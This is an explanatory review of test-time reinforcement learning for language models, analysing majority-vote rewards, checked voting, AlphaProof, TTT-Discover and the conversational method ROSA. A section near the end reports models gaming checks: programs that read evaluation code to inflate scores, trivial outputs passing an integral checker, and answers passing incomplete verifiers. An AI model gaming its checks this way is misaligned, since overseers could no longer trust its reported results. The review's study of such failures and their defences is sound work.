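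These rules still reward the wrong answer in the eight-response example. That answer, 12, has half the votes and leads by 25 percentage points, so it easily qualifies for a positive label. If we ignore the small entropy term, responses with that answer get a reward of 0.5 and all the others get 0. GRPO then rescales these rewards to +1 and −1, the same values as under TTRL.

SCRL makes more difference when the votes are scattered. Few of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial answers on AIME 2024 would qualify for a positive label. Training would then rely mainly on the negative labels, which Yan and colleagues found almost always correct in a run on AMC. However, GRPO compares responses within a group, so penalizing rare answers also reinforces more common ones, including any common mistake. If no answer gets either label, the entropy term is the only reward left, so SCRL becomes a confidence reward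 on those questions. The term's weight of 0.1 doesn't keep its effect small, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

SCRL's gains over TTRL were uneven. With 32 responses per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 over five benchmarks with SCRL, up from 41.6 with TTRL. Most of that gain came from Minerva, a set of physics-based mathematics problems. TTRL peaked there at 14.5 and then deteriorated, while SCRL prevented this failure and reached 41.6. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 2.8 points, nearly all of it from AIME 2025.

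With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL scored 29.5 on Minerva, below TTRL's 31.6. Yan and colleagues think this model had too little physics knowledge to produce clear majorities. Its correct answers also came in several equivalent forms that the program counted separately, so SCRL often gave no positive label. Doubling the number of responses raised TTRL to 33.5 but left SCRL at 29.5.

SCRL also preserved more of the model's ability to solve a problem within several tries. Training Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 with TTRL lowered its chance of solving an AMC problem at least once in 16 tries from 67.5% to 54.2%, while training with SCRL lowered it to 60.2%. Accuracy on a single try rose by about four points under both methods, so what declined was the model's ability to find unusual solutions.

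### Treating agreement and disagreement differently

SCRL is based on the assumption that wrong answers are easier to recognise than right ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea for a different method in *TTPO*. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026, the pseudo-label was wrong for about 85% of the questions. In those cases, about 79% of the responses that disagreed with the label were also wrong. They conclude that penalising responses that disagree with the label is usually safe, even when the vote can't be trusted.

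The 79% figure is less reassuring than it looks, for the same reason as the "lucky hit". About one in five of these penalised responses was correct. When the majority answer is wrong, every correct response disagrees with it, so on those questions a penalty for disagreement penalises correct responses more often than random penalties would.

TTPO's treatment of agreeing responses is more original. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, in thinking mode, or answer directly, in direct mode. TTPO uses a frozen copy of the model in thinking mode as a teacher and includes the majority answer in the teacher's prompt. At each token of an agreeing response, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the direct mode's probabilities towards the teacher's. This method, called self-distillation, provides a signal at every token instead of the single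 number per response that a vote provides.

Disagreeing responses get the usual negative GRPO advantage, but only on the half of their tokens that look most anomalous. These are tokens the model gave a low probability at a point where it was otherwise fairly certain. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 so that it doesn't far outweigh the distillation. Each update uses four agreeing and four disagreeing responses out of 64.

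The table gives average accuracy on three recent mathematics competitions, with thinking mode on.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | TTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.0 | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 63.0 | 65.3 |

The gain over TTRL is five points for the smallest model and 2.3 for each of the others. All the trained scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which a developer couldn't identify without an answer key.

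Most of TTPO's improvement seems to come from the thinking mode rather than the vote. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.8 before training and 48.9 after TTPO. Distillation from a teacher without the majority answer in its prompt gave 45.7. In a separate run on a general training set, including the answer in the teacher's prompt added only 0.7 points.

The method's largest gains have the same explanation. With thinking mode off, TTPO raised the three models' averages on five competitions by 25 to 36 points, to 34.7, 50.5 and 56.7. With thinking mode on, the untrained models already scored 34.6, 56.0 and 58.6. TTPO had mostly taught the models to do without thinking mode what they could already do with it. This is useful and may be safer than reinforcing votes, but it requires a model with a stronger mode to copy.

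Wang, Lu and colleagues also report that TTPO did better with majority answers than with true ones. This is weak evidence for voting, because the two kinds of answer differ in how many responses they leave to distill from. On hard questions, few or no responses match the true answer, while some always match the majority answer, even when it is wrong.

### Smaller steps when the vote is shaky

The fourth repair, which Wang and colleagues call PC-Dr.DPO, is meant to make smaller updates when votes are unreliable. It replaces GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In each pair, the preferred response is the one that ends in the chosen pseudo-answer.

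Each pair has a value ν, the probability that the current policy prefers the first response. It depends on how far training has raised that response relative to the other since the model wrote them. The weight of a pair within its question is proportional to

ν^(1/β), with β = 2κ

where κ is the share of responses that gave the most frequent answer. If that answer has only a quarter of the responses, the exponent is 2, and if it has nearly all of them, the exponent is close to ½. A weak vote therefore puts more weight on pairs that the policy already ranks in the preferred order. Those pairs produce small gradients, so the whole update tends to be smaller.

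The weighting may have little effect in practice. At the start of each step, the model has not changed since it wrote the responses, so ν is 0.5 for every pair and all the weights are equal, whatever the vote. The weights can differ only in later updates within the step. Still, replacing the variable β with a constant lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score from 45.8 to 42.0 on AMC and from 73.3 to 72.3 on MATH-500. The AMC drop is larger than this mechanism would suggest, and the comparison is worth repeating on other models.

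PC-Dr.DPO also changes how the system picks the pseudo-answer. It measures how much the previous update raised the log-probability of each response, adds up these changes for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. This scored 1.2 points higher than counting votes on AMC and 1.9 points higher on MATH-500. But if the previous update favoured a wrong answer, the new score tends to favour it again.

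Wang and colleagues report that their method, PC-Dr.DPO, matched or beat the best of three others (TTRL, RENT and Co-Reward) in 24 of 30 settings. According to the scores in their table, it won in 18 and tied in four, while every method collapsed in the remaining two of those 24. On MATH-500, it led TTRL by 0.3 to 2.4 points. It made the greatest difference on the 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, where TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 39.5 to 10.9 and PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3. Some of the improvement may come from another component of the method, a cache of earlier answers that limits forgetting. These scores come from the end of training rather than the best checkpoint, so they are a fairer guide to unsupervised use than TTPO's.

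### Asking the question another way

If a model's answer depends on how a question is worded, a vote across several wordings should be less likely to produce a wrong answer. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) had the model rewrite each question, then rewarded agreement both within each version and across all of them. On eight models, this averaged between 1.4 and 7.5 points more than TTRL. However, the rewriting prompt includes the majority answer and requires the new versions to keep it, so a mistake in the first vote can carry over into them.

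Rewording the questions doesn't reliably help. Co-Reward also uses paraphrased questions, and it scored above TTRL in only two of the 30 settings that Wang and colleagues tested.

Researchers have also applied voting to models that read images. *TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for frequent answers with a term that controls how varied the answers are. In an object-recognition test, accuracy rose as the model became less uncertain. *TTRSD* compares answers across several views of the same input and concentrates its updates on the words that depend most on the image.

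### What more samples cannot reveal

All these repairs make a vote less noisy or limit the damage from a weak one. In the eight-response example, though, the vote isn't especially weak, and the model's favourite answer is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues give an exact formula for how noise in the vote and a wrong favourite combine. Finite-rollout variation, V, is the chance that m votes pick a different winner from the model's favourite. Population-majority bias, B, is 1 if the favourite is wrong and 0 if it is right. The chance that the vote gives the wrong label is then

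U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

If the favourite is right, U = V. If it is wrong, U = 1 − V, because the vote can only be right by accident. They also show that V shrinks exponentially as m grows:

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

where ρ is the chance that a single response is correct. The actual error is usually well below this bound. The table gives approximate chances that the vote picks the wrong answer.

| Chance that one response is right | 33 votes | 65 votes | 257 votes |
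|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 40% | 88% | 95% | 99.95% |

As the number of votes grows, the share of wrong labels across a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, so more votes alone can't remove these errors.

A more sophisticated reward can't avoid this problem if it is calculated only from the same responses. Suppose 60% of a model's responses end in A and 40% in B. The responses and their probabilities are the same whether the correct answer is A or B, so any reward calculated from them alone is also the same. A reward that favours the correct answer in one case must therefore favour the wrong answer in the other.

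Such a reward can still be right more often than a plain vote if correct responses tend to look different from wrong ones. Yan and colleagues found lower entropy in correct responses than in wrong ones on four mathematics benchmarks, although the gap on MATH-500 was small (0.245 against 0.272). But they needed the true answers to discover this. A developer working on a new subject without an answer key has to assume that the pattern holds there, and it is least likely to hold when the model confidently states a misconception.

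Wang and colleagues showed how misleading the internal signals can become when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where it initially got 0.8% of its responses right. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training, yet the winning answer's share of the votes rose to nearly 100% as accuracy fell to zero. PC-Dr.DPO also collapsed on this benchmark, because it becomes less conservative as the vote becomes more decisive.

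The limit applies to a fixed policy, but training can change which answer a model favours. Wang and colleagues tracked the MATH-500 questions that the starting model's vote had got right. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still solved about 90% of them and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct nearly all, and both models also solved some that the first vote had missed. The researchers needed the answer key to tell these gains from the losses. Without one, a system needs other evidence from outside the model, such as a program that can check the answer.

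## What changes when a machine can check or score the answer?

A program that tests an answer against the question can distinguish correct answers from mistakes even when the model is confident in both, because its result depends on whether the answer is right, not on how many responses agree with it.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Four numbers allow 4! × 4³ × 5 = 7,680 combinations of order, operators and brackets, and a solver may have to try many of them, while a checker evaluates only one. If the numbers are 4, 7 and 9 and the target is 19, the checker can confirm 4 × 7 − 9 with one multiplication and one subtraction. He et al. point to the same gap between solving and checking in programming and mathematics. Running a program against its tests is far quicker than writing it, and the proof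 assistant Lean can check in seconds a proof that took a mathematician years to find.

With an exact checker, the model can learn from a single correct response, even if all the others agree on the same wrong answer. If one of 64 responses is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so GRPO gives it an advantage of about +7.9. But this works only if the model sometimes finds the right answer.

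### Giving checked answers more votes

Many questions have no exact checker. A program can't tell whether 204 is the answer to a competition problem without solving the problem. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used a partial check instead. A second language model reads the question and a response, then writes a short Python program to recalculate the answer. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response counts as ω votes instead of one:

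votes for answer a = (responses ending in a that fail the check) + ω · (responses ending in a that pass)

The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training continues as in TTRL. Setting ω to 1 gives the plain majority vote. Results were best with ω at about 5.

In the earlier example of eight responses, the wrong answer 12 had four votes and the correct answer 15 had two. If the check passes only the two responses that end in 15, 15 wins by ten votes to four. GRPO then gives every response the advantage it would have had with an answer key.

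The real checker was much less reliable. It judged between 73% and 75% of responses correctly, and fewer than 40% of those it approved were right. Rejecting every response would have been more accurate but useless for voting. The check still helped because it approved roughly half of the correct responses and, judging from the reported rates, only about a fifth of the wrong ones. At ω = 5, a correct response is worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 votes on average, and a wrong one 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The right answer therefore wins a large vote if it has more than 60% as many responses as its strongest rival. In the example it has only half as many, so the wrong answer, 12, would still lead on average, by 7.2 votes to 6. A mistake that misleads both models would make the right answer even less likely to win.

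The table gives the accuracy of single responses, in per cent. The averages cover AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | AIME, TTRL | AIME, checked votes | Average, TTRL | Average, checked votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 20.8 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 40.0 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
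| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 17.1 | 35.4 | 38.2 |

Checked voting beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons, by 0.6 to 5 points. The largest gain, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 31.6%, equals one and a half of the 30 AIME questions. The TTRL score for that model comes from the original experiments, which used a different sampling temperature and allowed slightly longer responses, so those settings may explain some of the difference.

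Liao and colleagues found that the plain majority vote was wrong much more often on harder benchmarks such as AIME, where most first votes in the original TTRL experiments were wrong. Yet the check changed the majority answer on only 5.4% of AIME questions, compared with 10.8% on AMC and 12.9% on MATH-500. The vote can only select an answer the model has already given, and on the hardest questions the model may not have given a correct one. Many of the changes probably weren't corrections, since accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only one or two points.

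How much a checker helps depends heavily on its quality. On AIME, a second model that judged Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses without running any code raised its score from 15.8 to 18.3, and running the code raised it to 20.8. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote its own checking programs, it scored only 16.7, although the other two models tested this way kept nearly all of their gains. Training with a half-billion-parameter checker gave worse results than training with plain voting. That checker often copied the response's answer into the program and printed it, so wrong answers passed.

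The gain was much larger on logic puzzles in which one kind of character always tells the truth and another always lies. The second model translated each proposed solution into logical constraints, and the solver Z3 tested them. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while plain TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

For a small set of questions, checking answers may be more useful than training the model. With 16 responses per question and checked votes, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8 on AIME, the same as the trained model with single responses. It scored slightly higher than the trained model on AMC but lower on MATH-500, at 65.5 against 74.6. Voting used about 96,000 tokens per question, compared with 1,630 for the trained model, not counting training.

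### When the model checks its own work

He et al. tested whether a model could train on its own checks. They used 4,000 Countdown puzzles and two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. After writing an expression, the model answered a second prompt asking whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target.

The paper is unclear about what produced the training reward. One sentence mentions a ground-truth scoring function, but a later passage describes the model's own verdict as the reward. The results support the second reading, because the reward was sometimes wrong, and an exact scorer's would not have been. The exact scorer appears to have been used to supply the rewards for a comparison run and to measure how accurate the model's verdicts were.

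He and colleagues offer the experiment as evidence for external rewards, but if the reward is the model's own verdict, it is intrinsic by the usual definition. Such a reward differs from a vote because judging an answer is easier for the model than writing one.

Self-checking worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the check. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, a low bar for a yes-or-no verdict, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. The instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base version improved only with the more detailed prompt, which included instructions not to look for a solution of its own and to reject malformed expressions.

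The result is encouraging, but a few lines of code can check Countdown answers perfectly. Self-checking would be most useful on tasks where nobody can write such a program, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model's checks are accurate enough on those tasks.

### Practising on easier versions of one problem

An exact checker doesn't help with a problem the model never solves, because every attempt scores 0. Simonds and Yoshiyama saw this when they trained Llama 3.2 3B on ten integrals that were too hard for it. Its accuracy on 100 other integrals never exceeded 3% and soon fell to zero. When they trained it on about 500 variants of each integral, most of them easier, its accuracy reached 82%.

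For the MIT Integration Bee exam, they used this idea twice. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 9,000 variants of questions from earlier exams, which raised its score on the 2025 exam from 50% to 73%. For each question it still got wrong, the model then wrote about 800 variants and trained on them for 100 steps. For a proposed integral F of a function f, the numerical checker that set the rewards compared

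F(c + 0.05) − F(c − 0.05) with the integral of f from c − 0.05 to c + 0.05

at five random values of c, and allowed a difference of up to 1%.

This second stage solved three or four more questions and brought the score to 90%. Simonds and Yoshiyama restored the weights after each question. They counted a question as solved if any attempt during the 100 steps was right, so the 90% isn't comparable to an ordinary single-response score. Test-time training also beat a fairer baseline, 100 attempts per question without further training. Without the first stage, test-time training solved none of these questions.

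Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, applied the approach to formal proofs. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, combines a three-billion-parameter network with a tree search. The network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain, and Lean rejects any invalid step.

When ordinary search fails on a theorem, a Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including simplifications, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A specialist copy of the network tries to prove or disprove the variants and the theorem itself, then trains on the successful attempts. Each proof step receives a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. The system stops working on the theorem and its variants once it proves the theorem.

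The table gives the percentage of problems solved. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the Putnam is an undergraduate mathematics competition.

| Method | Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

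The longest training runs used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest searches, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from training. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If search kept improving at that rate, 1,000 times as much search would bring the scores to about 56% and 53%, not far below those after training. The gains from search may well level off before then.

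At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of test-time training for each. This training changed only a specialist copy of the network, not the original. It took a lot of compute, though less than the roughly 80,000 TPU-days of reinforcement learning used to train the original network.

### Looking for one best solution

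Some problems have a score with no known maximum, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on one such problem at a time, with the aim of beating the best known solution. Their method, TTT-Discover, used the open model gpt-oss-120b and repeated four steps 50 times:

1. The system picks eight starting points from an archive of earlier solutions. It favours those that scored well or led to high scores, but gives neglected ones a chance too.
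2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each starting point.
3. A program scores all 512 attempts and adds the results to the archive.
4. The system updates an adapter, giving the most weight to the highest-scoring attempts.

At the end, the system returns the best solution it found. The adapter is then no longer needed, and it doesn't matter if the adapted model's average attempt is poor.

This calls for a different objective from ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose one approach always scores 0.6, while a riskier one scores 0.9 one time in ten and 0.3 otherwise. The riskier approach averages only 0.36, so training on average reward moves the model away from it. But someone who can make 64 attempts and keep the best will almost certainly get 0.9 from it. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

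J = (1/β) · log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score and E is the average over the model's attempts. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that J approaches the average reward as β approaches zero and the highest reward as β grows without limit. In the example, J favours the riskier approach once β is above about 7.3.

With a fixed β, small improvements hardly affect the update late in a run, when the scores are close together. TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group of attempts, so that the weights always have a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights. Dividing all the weight equally among half of the attempts would give the same divergence. If the gaps between scores shrink tenfold, β grows tenfold and the weights stay the same.

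The next table applies this rule to four attempts, leaving out the KL penalty and a correction for small groups.

| Score | GRPO advantage | TTT-Discover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.82 | +1.99 |
| 0.9 | +0.57 | −0.21 |
| 0.8 | +0.32 | −0.79 |
| 0 | −1.70 | −1.00 |

GRPO reinforces all three good attempts, whereas TTT-Discover reinforces only the best.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the results with the best earlier solutions and with 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model, the same number that TTT-Discover made.

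| Problem | Best earlier result | Untrained model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 GPU (microseconds, lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

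TTT-Discover beat the earlier result on four of these five problems, although the untrained model also beat the earlier result on the Erdős problem. The GPU program is the clearest success, but the method didn't beat the best human entry on a second GPU task.

Further runs on the first GPU task separate the effects of training and search. Independent attempts produced a best time of 5,352 microseconds. Reusing earlier solutions, without any training, cut this to 2,061. Adding training on average reward cut it only to 1,986, while adding training with the best-seeking objective cut it to 1,203. Without reuse, that objective reached only 5,274. Reuse made the biggest difference, and training added much to the gains from reuse only when it aimed for the best result rather than the average. The gaps are large, but these runs cover only one task.

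The cost was about $500 per problem on a commercial training service. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reran the objective on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, updating all of the model's weights instead of an adapter. Its 40-step runs used 16 H200 data-centre GPUs.

### Does the search need new weights?

Several papers from October 2026 change which part of the system is trained. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that proposes the next change in plain language, and a larger frozen model writes the solution. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to improve the tools and workflow that the solving model uses. *MELD* (2026) trains several agents at once, each with its own adapter, so they can specialise.

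A fourth paper, *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), describes a method that doesn't update the weights. It keeps a memory of lessons from scored attempts and uses it to guide later ones, which the paper presents as a more efficient alternative to test-time training. That is plausible, because reusing good solutions achieved a lot in a TTT-Discover experiment without any training. But adding training to reuse in the same experiment cut the running time by another 40%, so a memory would have to hold more than an archive of good solutions to replace training.

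### When a wrong answer passes the check

Searching for the single best score makes errors in the checker more dangerous. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is worthless but gets a higher score than any real solution. An error this rare has little effect on an average. Among 25,600 attempts, however, there is a 92% chance of at least one such error, and the search would then return a worthless attempt as the best solution. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single solution with a falsely high score can also dominate the choice of starting points and spread through the whole search. TTT-Discover would also update the model's weights to favor it.

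Small gaps in a checker are easy to miss. The integral checker would accept x²/2 as the integral of x + 0.001 about 95% of the time, because the missing term makes a difference of more than 1% only near zero. Simonds and Yoshiyama found that early models also passed the check with trivial outputs, such as the integration symbol itself, and added filters to reject them.

A model can exploit a scorer even without training. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a fixed model wrote programs for a cloud-scheduling task, and some of them used the evaluation code to find high-scoring answers. These programs typically scored above 0.015, while genuine solutions reached about 0.01. The researchers discarded everything above 0.015, but that rule would also discard a genuine solution that scored that high. Training can produce subtler failures. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes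 models whose answers pass an incomplete test without the reasoning its designers wanted.

One defence against cheating is to have another agent inspect the code of each candidate that passes. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* does this and excludes suspected cheats from the starting points. This should catch obvious cases, but the inspecting agent can also make mistakes.

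AlphaProof has a stronger safeguard. It runs every finished proof through standard Lean and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. This check is needed because AlphaProof's search environment uses temporary placeholders for unfinished parts of a proof. But Lean checks only the formal statement, so if the translation into Lean is wrong, AlphaProof may correctly prove a different theorem. Its automatic translator got 60% of a set of Olympiad problems right on the first try, and experts translated the 2024 problems by hand.

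A score can also mislead when the checker works correctly. TTT-Discover's GPU programs store some numbers at lower precision, which the competition allowed, but the organisers warned that this could make full workloads numerically unstable. TTT-Discover's program for removing noise from single-cell gene data raised a benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71 on data it hadn't trained on. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the program, cautioned that better scores on such metrics may not lead to new biological insights. The Erdős problem doesn't have this difficulty because its score is the bound itself, which anyone can recalculate from the published function.

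## Can a model learn from one user within a conversation?

Most requests don't come with a program that can check the answer, but the user can often tell whether the answer is good. ROSA (optimum-referenced one-step adaptation), which Wei and colleagues proposed in September 2025, uses the user's reaction to update the model during the conversation. A reward of +1 ends the exchange, and after a −1 the system makes one small update before the model tries again.

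To keep the wait short, ROSA trains very little of the model. One version adds an adapter of width 1 to the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. This involves about 0.002% of the model's parameters. The other version leaves the weights alone and adds a trained vector to the internal state just before the output layer. (Wei and colleagues have published code for both.)

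Both versions can make only simple changes to the model's output. Adding the same vector at every position gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, regardless of context. An adapter of width 1 also has just one pattern of bonuses and penalties, although the context determines how strongly it applies. Such an update can push a model away from what it has just written, but it has very little capacity to teach the model a new way to solve integrals.

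### From a rejection to a target probability

ROSA starts from the same objective that He and colleagues used to analyse majority voting, with the previous turn's policy as the reference. As before, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. But the user has reacted to only one response, so ROSA gives all the others a reward of 0. If the rejected response had probability p, the probabilities before rescaling add up to

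Z = p · e^(−1/β) + (1 − p)

and the target for the rejected response is

p′ = p · e^(−1/β) / Z

Every other response's probability rises by a factor of 1/Z.

Suppose the rejected response had a probability of 0.40 and β is 1. Then Z is 0.147 + 0.60, or 0.747. The target probability for the rejected response is 0.147/0.747, or about 0.20, and the probabilities of the other responses all rise by a factor of 1.34.

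The target doesn't show which of the other responses is right. If a second wrong answer started with a probability of 0.30 and the right answer with 0.05, they rise to 0.40 and 0.07. The user now probably sees the second wrong answer and rejects it too, which cuts its probability to 0.20. That raises the probability of every other response, so the first wrong answer climbs back to 0.26, while the right answer reaches only 0.09.

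A smaller β lowers the probability of a rejected answer faster. At β = 0.25, the first rejection would cut it from 0.40 to about 0.01. Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 1.75. Smaller values often improved accuracy faster in the early turns, but all the values led to similar accuracy after ten turns.

### A gradient step with a calculated size

ROSA still has to find the change in weights, Δθ, that moves p to p′. It assumes that the probability changes in proportion to the weights over a small distance. If g is the gradient of the response's probability, this gives

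g · Δθ = p′ − p

This is a single equation with thousands of unknowns, so it has many solutions. Wei and colleagues solve it by least squares with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that avoids building a huge matrix. For a single response, though, the procedure finishes after one iteration, and the answer is simple enough to write down:

Δθ = (p′ − p) · g / ‖g‖²

The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so g = p · ∇log π(y | x). ROSA's update therefore points in exactly the same direction as an ordinary policy-gradient step on the same response with a reward of −1. ROSA differs only in calculating the size of the step from the target, whereas the ordinary method multiplies by a fixed learning rate. (A version that set a separate target for each token would have several equations and needn't reduce to this.)

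In one of the paper's main comparisons, Wei and colleagues tested ROSA against plain reinforcement learning with one response per turn. Plain reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B from 55.8% to 59.6% on MATH, the set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn, while ROSA reached 65.8%. The gap was much larger with Qwen3-0.6B, where plain reinforcement learning reached 26.2% and ROSA 50.2%. They attribute ROSA's advantage to its "principled optimization strategy". But the KL penalty has no gradient at the start of a turn, so the two methods should begin by moving the weights in the same direction. The plain version may only have taken steps of the wrong size, and a sweep over learning rates would show whether anything else contributes to the gap.

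### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's theorems concern the gap between the model and an ideal policy π_user, which gives each response the probability the user would want it to have. They measure the gap as the KL divergence D(π_user ‖ π). Let q be the probability that π_user gives to the rejected response. If the update hits its target exactly, the gap changes by

log Z + q/β

When the user is right to reject the response, q is 0 and only log Z remains. Z is below 1, so log Z is negative and the gap shrinks, by 0.29 in the example with p = 0.40. The paper's second theorem is that the improvements from successive turns add up.

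The guarantee fails if the rejection is a mistake. If the user rejects the only satisfactory response, so that q is 1, the gap grows by 0.71, more than twice the gain from a correct rejection.

(One version of the paper instead gives the guaranteed improvement as q/β. Its proof sets the reward to +1, although the algorithm updates only after a −1, and the formula would promise no improvement whenever the user was right to reject.)

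The theorems also assume that the prompt stays the same and that every update is exact. In a real conversation, each turn adds a failed answer and a complaint to the prompt, so the next answer depends on the policy for a new prompt, which the theorems don't cover. The updates are also inexact. A third theorem allows for this by adding an error term proportional to the squared size of each update, and it guarantees progress only while the improvement exceeds that error. Wei and colleagues acknowledge their experiments don't show that this condition holds at every update.

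For long text, the approximation error is very unlikely to be smaller than the guaranteed improvement. When the probability p of the rejected response is small, the guaranteed improvement is about (1 − e^(−1/β)) · p. A one-word answer could plausibly have a probability of 0.40, but a 500-token solution with an average token probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³. When β is 1, rejecting that solution guarantees an improvement of less than 10⁻²³, and the approximation error would have to be even smaller.

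The theory explains very little about why the next solution might be better. Any real benefit must come from the shared weights, because making one solution less probable also affects similar ones. That could suppress other solutions with the same mistake, but also correct solutions that begin with the same words, and the theorems don't distinguish between these cases.

### Ten attempts at each problem

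In the main experiments, software simulates the user and tells the model after each wrong attempt that the answer was wrong. The model gets up to ten turns per problem. The baseline model gets the same messages, but its weights stay fixed. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. The system restores the original weights before the next problem.

The reward comes either from comparing the final answer with an answer key or from a judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that sees the reference solution and gives a score between −1 and +1. The table shows the percentage of MATH problems solved within ten turns, using the output-layer version of ROSA.

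| Model | Baseline | ROSA, answer key | ROSA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.0 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.0 | 63.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

Qwen3-8B also improved on other tasks with the judge's rewards. Its score rose from 27.6% to 40.3% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in many subjects, and from 78.0% to 83.7% on the HumanEval programming tasks. On AIME 2025, it went from solving 5 of the 30 problems to solving 11. With rewards from the answer key, the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 76.4% to 87.8% on MATH.

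Wei and colleagues also report the share of initial failures that the model later corrected. For Qwen3-8B with the answer key, ROSA raised this share from 23% to 40% on MATH and from 25% to 53% on MATH-500. The MATH figures imply that the model solved about 43 of every 100 problems on its first attempt, with or without ROSA. Of the remaining 57, it later corrected about 13 without ROSA and 23 with it.

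For Qwen3-0.6B, the same arithmetic implies a first-attempt accuracy of about 9% in the baseline run and 3% in the ROSA run, although ROSA hasn't changed anything at that point. The final scores may still be right, but the rise in this model's correction rate, from 17% to 49%, is less reliable.

ROSA also did about as well as training in advance on multi-turn conversations, which brought Qwen3-8B to 66.2% on MATH when done with reinforcement learning and 63.8% when the model learned to imitate another model's dialogues. ROSA doesn't require this advance training, but someone must judge every attempt at every new problem.

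### Longer conversations and waiting times

An appendix extends the MATH test of Qwen3-0.6B to 20 turns.

| Turn | Baseline | ROSA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 50.2 |
| 15 | 27.2 | 57.4 |
| 20 | 27.2 | 64.8 |

These scores show that ROSA keeps solving problems after the baseline has stopped. Wei and colleagues present them as evidence that ROSA stays stable, but a problem counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, so the scores can't fall no matter how much the model deteriorates on the remaining problems.

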